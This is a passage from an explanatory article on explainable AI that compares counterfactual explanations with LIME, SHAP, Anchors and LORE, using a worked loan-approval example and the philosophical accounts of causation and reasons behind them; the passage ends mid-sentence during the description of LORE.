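# Can counterfactual explanations be unified with feature attributions and rules such as LIME and Anchors?

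## What do LIME, Anchors and counterfactuals each tell a rejected applicant?

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input for which an automated system would have made a different decision. For example, a bank's model rejects Alice's loan application at her annual income of $20,000 but would have approved it at $35,000. Such explanations are appealing mainly because people like Alice can act on them. Researchers have developed them since 2017 within explainable AI, which aims to make the outputs of complicated models understandable to the people who build them, check them or are affected by their decisions.

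LIME, SHAP and Anchors explain the decision the model made. LIME and SHAP give each input feature (income, age, length of employment) a score for its part in the decision, while Anchors finds a short if-then rule that predicts the decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026), the source of the Alice example, separates explanations that answer "why", which give the factors behind a decision, from those that answer "why not", which give ways to change it. A rejected applicant probably has both questions. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2020) puts combining the two kinds of explanation first in its list of open problems.

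### The lender and the eight possible applicants

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses "black box" for models that predict well but whose logic is hidden, such as deep neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. Here the term covers any model being explained. An explainer can submit inputs to the black box and collect its outputs without seeing inside it. Methods that work on any black box are called model-agnostic. The methods below are also local, which means each explains one decision about one person, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs.

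Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a steady job and collateral, or has a guarantor, who promises to repay if the borrower does not. As a formula, the black box is (job AND collateral) OR guarantor. Our applicant has a steady job but no collateral or guarantor, so the lender refuses.

This model has only eight possible inputs, so a reader can work out by hand what each method returns and compare it with the truth. We assume that all eight are equally likely. A real credit model has many more features and a boundary too complex to write on one line.

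| Steady job | Collateral | Guarantor | Lender's decision | Linear fit (see below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | 0 |
| yes | no | no | refuse (our applicant) | 0.25 |
| no | yes | no | refuse | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | no | approve | 0.5 |
| no | no | yes | approve | 0.75 |
| yes | no | yes | approve | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | approve | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | 1.25 |

### LIME

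LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the black box with a simple model that only has to be accurate near one input. LIME generates perturbed versions of the applicant's record and runs the black box on each. It then weights each version by its closeness to the real record and fits a linear model, called the local surrogate, to the weighted results. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

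Formally, LIME picks the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the samples z, f(z) is the black box's answer, and π(z) is the proximity weight, typically an exponential that falls with the squared distance from the applicant. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, for instance on the number of features with a nonzero coefficient. The first term measures how badly the surrogate mimics the black box. Researchers call a close match high fidelity.

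If the eight inputs are the samples and, for now, have equal weight, least squares gives coefficients of 0.25 for the job, 0.25 for collateral and 0.75 for the guarantor, with an intercept of zero. Each coefficient is the difference between two approval rates. The lender approves three of the four possible applicants with a job and two of the four without, so the job's coefficient is 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25. It approves all four applicants with a guarantor and one of the four without, so the guarantor's coefficient is 0.75. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) interprets LIME's coefficients the same way, as estimates of the difference in an outcome's probability between samples with a feature value and samples without it.

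The applicant learns that a guarantor counts three times as much as collateral, and that collateral counts exactly as much as the job she already has. Both statements are fair summaries of the lender's policy, but she can't tell from them that collateral alone would get her the loan. Mothilal and Tan point out that, in general, a feature's importance for a prediction does not imply that changing the feature is necessary or sufficient to reach a different outcome.

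The surrogate does contain the missing fact. Adding collateral raises the applicant's score from 0.25 to 0.5, and classifying applicants by a cut-off just under 0.5 reproduces all eight of the lender's decisions. But a list of three coefficients doesn't include the cut-off, so the applicant can't tell how much of an increase is enough.

The equal weights were a simplification. LIME weights samples by their proximity to the applicant, which changes the coefficients considerably. If each feature that differs from the applicant's halves a sample's weight, the coefficients become 0.22 for the job, 0.44 for collateral and 0.78 for the guarantor. If each difference instead cuts the weight to a hundredth, they become about 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99. As the weight left after each difference approaches zero, the job's coefficient approaches 0 and the other two approach 1, which matches the fact that changing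 the collateral or the guarantor alone would reverse the decision, while changing the job alone would not. Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore turns LIME's explanation from a summary of the lender's policy into something close to a list of counterfactuals.

This convergence is largely due to the yes-or-no features. If a feature is continuous, such as income, and the black box returns only "approve" or "refuse", a narrow enough neighbourhood around most rejected applicants contains only refusals, so every coefficient is zero.

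### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, also gives each feature a score, but it computes the scores using game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each adds to every possible sub-team. SHAP treats the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings.

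To apply the idea one must decide what a prediction "without" a feature means. The usual answer is to fix the features in a set S at the applicant's values, draw the others from a collection of comparison records (the background data), and average the black box's answers. Call that average v(S). With n features, the score of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

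where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out. The factorials average the feature's contribution over every order in which the features could join.

With three features the weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after each one of the other two, and 1/3 for joining last. Take the eight equally likely inputs as background data and consider collateral, which our applicant lacks:

- Joining first, the fact "no collateral" lowers the approval rate from 5/8 to 1/2, a change of −1/8.
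- Joining after the job, it lowers the rate from 3/4 to 1/2, a change of −1/4.
- Joining after "no guarantor", it lowers the rate from 1/4 to 0, again −1/4.
- Joining last, it lowers the rate from 1/2 to 0, a change of −1/2.

The weighted sum is −7/24. The same arithmetic gives −5/12 for the missing guarantor and +1/12 for the steady job. The three scores add up to −5/8, which is the applicant's result of 0 minus the average approval rate of 5/8. Shapley values always add up to this difference, but LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to.

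The job and collateral had equal coefficients in the unweighted linear fit. SHAP gives the job a small positive score and the lack of collateral a fairly large negative one, because it scores the values that this applicant has and not the features in general. The guarantor outweighed collateral by three to one in the linear fit, but outweighs it by ten to seven in SHAP.

The background data matter as much to SHAP as the neighbourhood does to LIME. If the applicant is compared with a single approved borrower who has a job and collateral but no guarantor, collateral receives the whole −1 and the other features receive 0. If she is compared with a borrower who was approved on a guarantor alone, the guarantor receives the −1. All these scores are correct, but they depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The formula runs over every subset of the features, and thirty features have more than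 a billion subsets, so programs for general black boxes estimate the values from samples.

### Anchors

In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME with Anchors, a method that produces a rule instead of scores. An anchor is a set of conditions that the applicant meets, and the black box almost always gives the same decision when those conditions are met. It is a factual rule because it concerns the decision actually made.

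A candidate rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same decision as the applicant, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. Anchors looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, commonly 0.95. Nobody can compute precision exactly on a real model, so the method requires only high confidence that the rule's precision reaches the threshold.

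The search builds rules from the bottom up. It begins with the empty rule, tries adding each condition that the applicant satisfies, keeps the few most precise candidates, and extends those in turn. To estimate a candidate's precision the program samples inputs that satisfy it and queries the black box, and it spends most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. For the rejected applicant there are only eight candidates:

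| Candidate rule for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (no conditions) | 3/8 | 1 |
| steady job | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| no collateral | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no guarantor | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| steady job, no collateral | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| steady job, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| no collateral, no guarantor | 1 | 1/4 |
| steady job, no collateral, no guarantor | 1 | 1/8 |

The search starts with the empty rule and adds "no guarantor". That rule has a precision of only 3/4, so the search also adds "no collateral". The anchor is therefore "no collateral and no guarantor", with precision 1 and coverage 1/4. With a precision threshold of 0.7, the search would have stopped at "no guarantor", which covers twice as many inputs but is wrong for a quarter of them.

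The anchor seems to answer "why did the lender refuse?" better than either set of scores. It is exact for this lender, and it shows that the applicant's job could not have saved the application. It is less clear about what she could do next. If she reads that she was refused because she had no collateral and no guarantor, she could easily conclude that she needs both, when either would be enough.

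She also cannot work out the remedy from the rule. The same rule, with the same precision and coverage, is also a valid anchor for an applicant who has no job. Collateral would reverse the decision for our applicant but not for the jobless one, because the lender accepts collateral only alongside a job. An anchor describes a region where the decision is settled and gives no information about what happens outside it, although the complete set of such rules has an exact logical link to the minimal changes that reverse a decision.

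### The nearest approved applicant

Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning in 2017, as an optimisation problem. As Verma and colleagues restate it, the task is to find the input x′ closest to the applicant x for which the black box returns the desired answer y′. To make this easier to solve, the constraint moves into the objective:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

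Here d is a distance and λ sets how heavily a wrong answer counts. When features have different scales, a common choice of d divides each change by that feature's typical spread and adds up the results, so that a thousand dollars of income and a year of employment become comparable. Wachter's original method follows the gradient of the objective, so it needs a differentiable model, but with eight inputs we can use enumeration instead.

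Let d count the changed features, and let approval be 1 and refusal 0. The objective is λ if the applicant stays as she is, since the answer is wrong and the distance is zero. It is 1 if she adds either collateral or a guarantor, and 2 if she adds both. It is λ + 1 if she gives up her job, because she is still refused and one feature has changed. If λ is below 1, changing nothing gives the lowest value, but that is no explanation. Maximising over λ prevents this by increasing the penalty for wrong answers. If λ is above 1, the same applicant with collateral and the same applicant with a guarantor tie for the lowest value, so both are counterfactuals.

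The counterfactuals give her the advice she was missing, but not the reasons for it. In particular, they don't mention her job, because it stays the same in both counterfactual points. Yet the collateral only helps her because she has that job. If she leaves it for a better-paid but less steady one so that she can buy a house to pledge, the lender will refuse her again.

Amgoud and Cooper distinguish the two pieces of advice. A change is weakly valid if it reverses the decision for this applicant with everything else held fixed. It is strongly valid if every input containing the new values receives a different decision, whatever its other features. Adding a guarantor is strongly valid and adding collateral is only weakly valid, but they would look alike on the applicant's letter. Verma and colleagues also list as an open problem the need to tell people what must not change. In their example,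 a person takes a better-paid job to raise her income but loses her length of employment, which the model also counted.

The tie itself raises a question of presentation, since a method that returns a single nearest point would pick one of the two more or less arbitrarily. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) returns a set. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Examples*, argue that counterfactuals should be feasible for the user and also differ from one another. For k counterfactual points c₁ … cₖ, DiCE minimises

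(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms are Wachter's, averaged over the set. The third rewards diversity. K is a matrix of similarities between the counterfactual points, and the entry for each pair is 1/(1 + the distance between them). Its determinant is zero when two points coincide and grows as they move apart.

For k = 2, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between the two points. It is 0 if both options are "add collateral", and 8/9 if one is to add collateral and the other is to add a guarantor, because those points differ in two features. So with sensible weights, DiCE returns both routes.

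If the weight on diversity is unreasonably high, more than roughly ten times the weight on proximity, DiCE instead selects the most diverse pair of suggestions that win approval. These are "add collateral" and "find a guarantor and give up the job", which differ in all three features and have a diversity score of 15/16. The second suggestion would lead to approval, but nobody should give it to an applicant.

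### What counts as a good counterfactual

That last suggestion meets the definition of a counterfactual, so researchers have added further requirements to the definition. Verma and colleagues collect most of them, using a bank customer as their example.

- Validity: the black box itself, and not merely a surrogate, gives the desired decision at the counterfactual point. As a figure, validity is the share of proposed counterfactuals that pass this test.
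- Proximity: the change is small. If $10,000 of extra income is enough, advice to earn another $50,000 is valid and not much use.
- Sparsity: the change touches few features. There is no agreed limit, but one group of researchers draws the line at two.
- Plausibility, or closeness to the data: the changed record resembles records that the model could have met in training, and respects the usual correlations between features. Common measures are the distance to the nearest training records and tests for outliers.
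- Actionability: the change involves only what the person can alter. No one can become ten years younger. A credit score is a subtler case, because it does change but only as a result of changes in other things, such as income or debt.
- Respect for causal relations: changes that bring others with them must include those others. A new degree takes years, so a counterfactual that adds a master's and leaves age alone describes nobody.
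- Diversity: where the method returns several counterfactuals, they offer real alternatives, so that the person can choose the easiest.

The literature calls a counterfactual "recourse" if the affected person can also carry it out. Both suggestions in the loan example are valid, close and sparse. Whether they are recourse depends on whether the applicant owns anything or has a solvent relative, and the lender's formula includes neither factor.

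The requirements can conflict. The shortest path across the decision boundary may end at a combination of features that no real customer has, in which case a plausible counterfactual is further away. Verma and colleagues treat this as a trade-off and add one penalty term per requirement to Wachter's objective. A counterfactual may also become invalid if the lender replaces the model before the applicant has saved enough. Verma and colleagues cite revision cycles of 12 to 18 months at banks and credit card companies. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, therefore treat robustness as a separate requirement, because without it a counterfactual's validity is in doubt.

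Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can meet all three of these reasonable demands for every model and every person: it always returns an explanation, it mentions only values the person does not yet have, and those values guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are.

An explanation that guarantees an outcome sometimes has to include part of the applicant's present situation, which plain lists of changes leave out. For example, a slightly stricter lender might drop the guarantor route and require both a job and collateral. For an applicant with a job but no collateral, the only new values available are "collateral" and "no job". Collateral alone doesn't guarantee approval, since someone with collateral but no job is rejected, and losing her job would guarantee rejection. To guarantee approval, the explanation would have to be "job and collateral", which includes the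 job she already has.

In 2020, researchers were largely guessing how much all this matters to applicants. Verma and colleagues regarded a user study as the gold standard for judging counterfactuals, but found none in the 39 papers they had collected. The requirements above stood in for how easily applicants could act on the advice.

### Research Challenge 1

Sahil Verma, John Dickerson and Keegan Hines ended their 2020 review with a numbered list of research challenges, the first of which is headed "Unify counterfactual explanations with traditional 'explainable AI.'" They argue that a counterfactual gives people something to act on but does not identify "the principal reason for the original decision". Having both would be useful because the reason helps an applicant understand the model's logic. They name LIME and Anchors as methods that supply such reasons, along with Grad-CAM, a technique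 for image classifiers.

In the loan example, meeting this request would mean telling the applicant both "the lender refused because you have neither collateral nor a guarantor" and "either one would change the decision, provided you keep your job". None of the methods above produces both statements.

Verma and his colleagues knew of one attempt, LORE, by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues, which fits a small decision tree around the input and takes both a rule and its counterfactuals from the branches. They objected that the LORE paper did not show the counterfactuals it generated and that the method missed other requirements on the list.

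It is unclear whether everyone saw a need for a unified method. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2021), a short paper by the same three authors on why industry had been slow to adopt counterfactuals, drew partly on their experience at a company that monitors models, and it does not list the lack of unification as an obstacle. But the review still listed unification as the first challenge in November 2022, when it had six authors and covered more than 350 papers. *ACM Computing Surveys* later published the review with the same six authors and the same title, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024).

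The 2022 text also adds a paragraph on two kinds of progress. Some researchers rank features with LIME or SHAP, then change or remove them in that order until the decision flips. Others start with counterfactuals and compute a feature's importance from how readily changing it alters the prediction.

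## Does a counterfactual already say why the decision was made?

Research Challenge 1 assumes that a counterfactual leaves out the reason for a decision. Verma, Dickerson and Hines wrote in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that counterfactuals "do not explicitly answer the 'why' part". Some researchers think almost the opposite, that a counterfactual answers "why?" well and feature scores answer it badly. If they are right, a counterfactual already gives the applicant her reason, and there is little left to unify.

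### Causes as difference-makers

Their view fits an account of causation that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. Lewis thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). An event E causally depends on an event C if E would not have happened without C. To judge this, Lewis considers the possible worlds most similar to the actual one in which C does not happen. Wachter and colleagues adopted this vocabulary in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, so it describes a "closest world" with a different score.

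Our applicant has a steady job but no collateral or guarantor, and the lender approves anyone with (job AND collateral) OR guarantor. The argument then runs:

1. A fact is a cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it.
2. If the applicant had had collateral, and nothing else had changed, the lender would have approved the loan.
3. So her lack of collateral was a cause of the refusal.
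4. To give a cause of a decision is to give a reason why it happened.

The second premise is unusually easy to check because anyone who can query a black box can change one input and look at the output, whereas nobody can rerun history. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock analyse causes similarly. They describe a system by equations, set one variable to a new value, leave the other equations alone and compute the result. The lender's formula is already such an equation. The test finds a cause of the lender's output, which need not be a cause of anything else. For example, it doesn't show that people with collateral repay their loans.

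Lewis came to accept absences as causes, since a gardener's failure to water the plants can kill them. On this view the absence of collateral can also be a cause, though calling it one may sound odd. But by the same reasoning, the Queen's failure to water the plants also caused their death. Lewis answered that every event has a great many causes, and which ones are worth mentioning depends on the context. For a lender, the candidates are limited to the model's inputs, but someone still has to choose among them.

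### The case against feature scores

Martens and Provost turned the idea into a method in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, three years before Wachter's paper. They explain why a program put a document in a certain class by finding a minimal set of words whose removal changes the class. In one example, removing six words stopped a web page from being classified as adult content. One of the six was "welcome", which makes sense because adult sites often greet visitors with a welcome and a notice about age. Martens and Provost present such sets as the exact reasons for a classification.

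In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) extended the definition to any kind of feature. They define an explanation as a set of features that is causal and irreducible. The set is causal if resetting all of its features to reference values, such as the average, changes the decision, and irreducible if no smaller part of the set would do the same. This is one version of a minimal change set, which is a minimal set of features that can reverse the decision when they change and the others stay fixed.

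They also criticize feature scores, using a made-up case with three features. Recast as a loan decision, the case has three warning signs, all present, and a lender who refuses if a risk score reaches 1. The applicant's score is 22. SHAP attributes 10 points to the third sign and 6 to each of the others, yet the third sign has no influence on the decision. It raises the score only when one of the other two is present, and either of those is enough for a refusal by itself.

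One can avoid this particular fault by computing SHAP for the decision instead of the score. A different one remains:

| When the lender refuses | SHAP scores of signs 1, 2 and 3 | Minimal sets to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 or sign 2 is present | ½, ½, 0 | {1, 2} |
| Signs 1 and 2 are both present | ½, ½, 0 | {1} or {2} |
| Only sign 1, only sign 2, or all three are present | ½, ½, 0 | {1} or {2} or {3} |

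The scores are the same in every row, but the changes the applicant would need to make differ. Under the first policy she must remove two signs, under the second removing either of the two is enough, and under the third she could remove the sign that scored zero. Therefore, no procedure can recover the counterfactuals from these scores alone.

The same thing happened with data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors trained a model on its loans and simulated a system that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four of the refused applicants they examined. But one of these applicants had six counterfactual explanations, another had fifteen, and only one explanation appeared in both lists. For the second applicant, the researchers then allowed only the loan amount and income to change. SHAP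 gave each a score of 0.5, and changing either was enough to get the loan approved. When they lowered the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the scores were still 0.5 each.

This is good evidence that feature scores can't replace counterfactuals, but weaker evidence that a counterfactual contains everything people mean by "why". Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation of a decision as a set of inputs that would reverse it, so counterfactuals do better partly by definition. They also concede that SHAP and LIME were designed to explain predictions, not decisions.

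### Principal reasons

The other side starts from a different idea of a reason. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that lenders give under US credit law. Official guidance suggests lenders can find these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed, then listing the factors on which she falls furthest behind. A counterfactual is instead based on her distance from the decision boundary, so it picks out small changes that would have reversed the decision rather than her worst deficiencies.

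The argument against counterfactuals can be put like this:

1. Someone who asks why a lender refused wants to know what counted most against her.
2. Methods for finding counterfactuals look for changes that are small or easy.
3. The easiest thing to change may not be the thing that counted most.
4. So a true counterfactual may leave out the main reason.

This is consistent with the first argument, because her lack of collateral can be a cause of the refusal without being the main one. The importance of the omission depends on how often and how badly it misleads people, and there are four arguments that it does mislead them.

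### Several counterfactuals for one decision

Our applicant could have reversed the refusal with collateral or with a guarantor. "Because you had no collateral" and "because you had no guarantor" are both true reasons, even though they name different features, since on Lewis's view an event can have two causes. Together they give the two conditions of the anchor, "no collateral and no guarantor". The complete list of counterfactuals therefore loses nothing here, but an applicant who receives only one of them gets half the reason.

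Listing every counterfactual is rarely practical. The Lending Club model had only twelve features but produced fifteen explanations for one person, and *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests that a complex model could have thousands. Someone, usually the lender, has to select a few. The paper compares the risk in this selection to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. A bank could search until it found a counterfactual that made its model look fair, and could show the customer one and the regulator another, without saying anything false.

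Another problem arises when a feature has more than two values. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish a change that would reverse the decision from a "necessary reason", a part of the person's present situation whose absence guarantees a different decision. In their example, a model suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. If the day had been hot, it would have picked the beach. This doesn't show that it picked the cinema because the day was freezing, since it would also have picked the cinema on a mild day. The input has a counterfactual but no necessary reason.

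Some philosophers would correct the claim to a contrastive one, that the model chose the cinema rather than the beach because the day was freezing rather than hot. A single counterfactual point supports only this weaker claim. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing counterfactual explainers return changes like the one from freezing to hot, not necessary reasons.

### A decisive feature that nobody can change

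Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses mainly because of age. Being five to ten years younger would have reversed the decision, and so would having $50,000 less debt together with $20,000 more income. A method that returns only feasible changes drops the first counterfactual and keeps the second, so the applicant never learns that age mattered most. Barocas and his co-authors warn of the same problem with race, where the applicant could believe that the decision depended on something under her control.

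Suppose a lender starts everyone at 100 points, subtracts 40 for applicants over age 60 and 1 for every $1,000 of debt, and approves scores of 60 or more. An applicant aged 65 who owes $2,000 scores 58. The nearest feasible counterfactual is to pay off the $2,000. That is true and helpful, but a younger applicant could owe $40,000 and still get the loan, so "we refused you because of your debts" would be a poor explanation of the refusal.

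A defender of counterfactuals can reasonably reply that age accounted for 40 of the 42 points the applicant lost but did not get her refused by itself, because with no debt she would have passed at 65. If we compute SHAP for the decision, comparing her with a younger person who has no debt, it attributes the refusal equally to age and debt. So age counted most toward the lost points, but neither feature clearly counted most toward the decision.

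This seems right, but it doesn't help the lender much. The applicant would surely want to know that people over 60 must be free of debt, because that is the part of the policy she might contest. She could have learned this from a valid counterfactual, "If you had been under 60, we would have approved the loan." The method left it out only because it favored small changes and excluded impossible ones. So the argument counts against two of the usual requirements on counterfactuals, proximity and actionability, when the aim is to give a reason, but it doesn't show that counterfactuals can't give one.

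### Two independent grounds for refusal

Suppose the stricter lender, who requires both a job and collateral, refuses an applicant who has neither. Either lack is enough for a refusal, so the lender would still have refused her if she had had only a job or only collateral. By Lewis's simple test, neither lack was a cause, which can't be right.

Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination. A standard example is two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgement about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock handles them by testing one factor while holding the other at a value it did not actually have. If the applicant had had collateral, having a job would have changed the decision, so her lack of a job counts as a cause after all.

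The definition from Fernández-Loría and his co-authors handles the case differently. Changing either feature alone does not reverse the decision, but changing both does, so the explanation is the pair: "we would have approved the loan if you had had a job and collateral". This is exactly right as advice but unclear as a reason, because it reads like one combined ground when there were two separate ones. A careful reader could work this out, since an irreducible set would have been smaller if one change had been enough, but few applicants will do so.

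Anchors has the opposite weakness. "No job" predicts refusal with precision 1, and so does "no collateral". Each is a sufficient reason, a minimal set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. The search only has to find one of them. If the applicant is told "no job", she has a complete and correct reason for the refusal, but she could find a job, apply again and still be refused because she has no collateral. Of the four arguments, this one best supports giving her both kinds of explanation, because each supplies what the other leaves out.

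### The choice of distance

The last argument is that the "closest" counterfactual depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the same job. Barocas and his co-authors imagine two lenders with different training data. One lender scales the features so that a year of employment equals $5,000 of income, and the other so that it equals $10,000. For the first lender, $8,000 equals 1.6 years, so the extra year is the nearest counterfactual. For the second, it equals 0.8 years, so the extra income is nearest. The two lenders could have the same policy and still give the same person different reasons.

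Fernández-Loría and his co-authors also need reference values, although they don't minimise a distance. They first used averages, and one applicant's loan was $16,122 above average, which was enough to explain the refusal. They then used the values expected of similar applicants whom the system had approved. The loan was only $123 above that expected value, and the applicant's six explanations were reduced to one, an annual income $32,568 lower than expected.

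The objection is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer attributions, because SHAP needs background data for the same purpose. Barocas and colleagues point out that any explanation that highlights a few features compares the applicant with some reference point, whether the decision boundary or a population average, and needs a common scale to do so. With yes-or-no features, the lender can list every minimal set of changes without a distance measure, and needs one only to choose from the list.

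They identify three more assumptions that counterfactuals and principal reasons share:

- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. In practice one action often moves several features. Someone who waits for a raise gains income and length of employment together, and may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests.
- The decision can be treated separately from the rest of the person's life. A man who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job won't stay in his old one to please a lender.
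- The model is stable, has only two outcomes, and always responds to a feature in the same direction. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. "Length of employment" then doesn't tell the applicant whether hers was too short or too long.

Combining the two kinds of explanation would fix none of this.

### Understanding before recourse

Because reasons and advice can conflict, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue for an "understanding-first" view, on which an explanation should above all give the main reasons for the decision, whether or not the person can act on them. Many researchers instead treat recourse as the ethical gold standard for explanations. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would let a lender offer recourse too, but only as a recommendation, never in place of the explanation.

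Their analogy is a fire that spreads through an apartment building because the landlord used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed fountains there. The tenants could act on this in their next home. The answer would still be outrageous, because it shifts responsibility from the landlord to the tenants.

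On this view, a counterfactual does not have to describe a change that someone could actually make. If a model uses age, an explanation should be free to vary age. To limit explanation hacking, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want researchers to register in advance how they select counterfactuals and to keep to that method even if people dislike the results.

One objection is that any true counterfactual adds something to a person's understanding. The reply is that it does, but some facts are core to that understanding and others are peripheral. For example, the moon's gravity has some effect on a falling apple, but someone who knew only that would hardly understand why apples fall.

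They offer little help with the harder question of how to tell the core from the periphery. One candidate they mention is closeness to the decision boundary, though they admit it has problems. For the 65-year-old with $2,000 of debt, closeness could easily select the debt. Another candidate is to look for features that matter across many people's decisions, which would be more likely to find age. They admit that counterfactual methods may be unsuited to weighing reasons, and recommend switching to other methods if so. Even defenders of counterfactuals as explanations may therefore need something like an attribution to decide which counterfactual to give.

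### Three meanings of "unify"

Researchers who want to unify the two kinds of explanation have at least three different goals in mind.

The first is a joint output, in which the person receives both a reason and a counterfactual, as Verma and his co-authors asked. It is easy to do this badly, by running two unrelated methods and printing both results. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that also lists unification as an open problem, suggests that attributions could be used to warn people about what they must not change. Its example is again the person whose length of employment resets when she moves to a better-paid job. The survey proposes that she could take a low causal score as a sign that a feature is safe to change.

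In our loan example that would be bad advice. The applicant's job had a SHAP score of +1/12, the smallest of the three, and a causal version of SHAP would give the same score because the features don't influence one another. But if she acquired collateral and gave up her job, the lender would refuse her. The score measures the job's part in the present decision, where it hardly mattered, and not its part in the approval she is trying to get. An output that combines a score with a counterfactual is useful only if the two are consistent.

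The second goal is conversion, which means computing one kind of explanation from the other. The table of warning signs shows that SHAP scores can't in general be converted to counterfactuals. It is more promising to start with counterfactuals, by generating many of them and counting how often each feature changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that a modified version of this count equals a modified version of the Shapley values, provided the counterfactuals meet certain conditions. The person doesn't need to see both explanations, since the program may discard the counterfactuals after counting.

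The third goal is a common definition from which both kinds of explanation follow. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues propose one based on necessity and sufficiency in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone reverses the decision, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the decision while the others vary. They associate counterfactuals mainly with necessity and other methods mainly with sufficiency. Our applicant's lack of collateral is fully necessary for the refusal, because changing it alone reverses the decision. It is only partly sufficient, because the lender refuses two of the four possible applicants without collateral and approves the two who have a guarantor. A common definition can establish how the two kinds of explanation are related, and when they must differ, without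 giving the applicant a method for producing either.

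## How does one local decision tree give both a rule and its counterfactuals?

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the input, and each path through it is an if-then rule that ends in a decision. The path the applicant follows gives a factual rule, which predicts the decision she received. The paths that end in the opposite decision give counterfactual rules. If a small tree imitates the black box well near one applicant, it is a local surrogate that provides both kinds of explanation. They can't contradict each other, because no input follows two paths.

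Take the lender who approves anyone with (job AND collateral) OR guarantor. A tree can reproduce this policy with three questions:

1. Does the applicant have a guarantor? If so, approve.
2. If not, does she have collateral? If not, refuse.
3. If she has collateral, does she also have a steady job? If so, approve; otherwise, refuse.

Our applicant has a steady job but no collateral or guarantor, so her path ends at the second question. Her factual rule is "no guarantor and no collateral, so refuse", the same rule that Anchors found. The two paths to approval are "guarantor" and "no guarantor, collateral and a steady job", and she fails one condition of each. She learns why the lender refused, that either a guarantor or collateral would reverse the decision, and that collateral only helps if she keeps her job. This is the combined answer described in Research Challenge 1.

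The explanation depends on the order of the tree's splits. A tree that splits on the job before the collateral is just as accurate and no larger, but the applicant's factual rule becomes "no guarantor, a steady job and no collateral, so refuse". The rule now lists her job as a reason for the refusal, although the lender would also have refused her without it.

### Finding neighbours on both sides

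Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), which fits such a tree to a black box that the program can only query. To train the tree, LORE needs records that resemble the applicant's, including some that the black box approves and some that it refuses. Random changes to the record of someone far from the decision boundary might produce almost no approvals. LORE therefore runs a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, once for neighbours with the applicant's own decision and once for neighbours with the opposite decision. Each search goes like this:

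1. Start with a population of identical copies of the applicant's record.
2. Score the records and keep the best.
3. Swap some feature values between pairs of records (crossover).
4. Replace some values at random, drawing the new ones from the feature's distribution in the data (mutation).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten generations and return the best records.

Write x for the applicant, z for a candidate neighbour and b for the black box. The scores in the two searches are:

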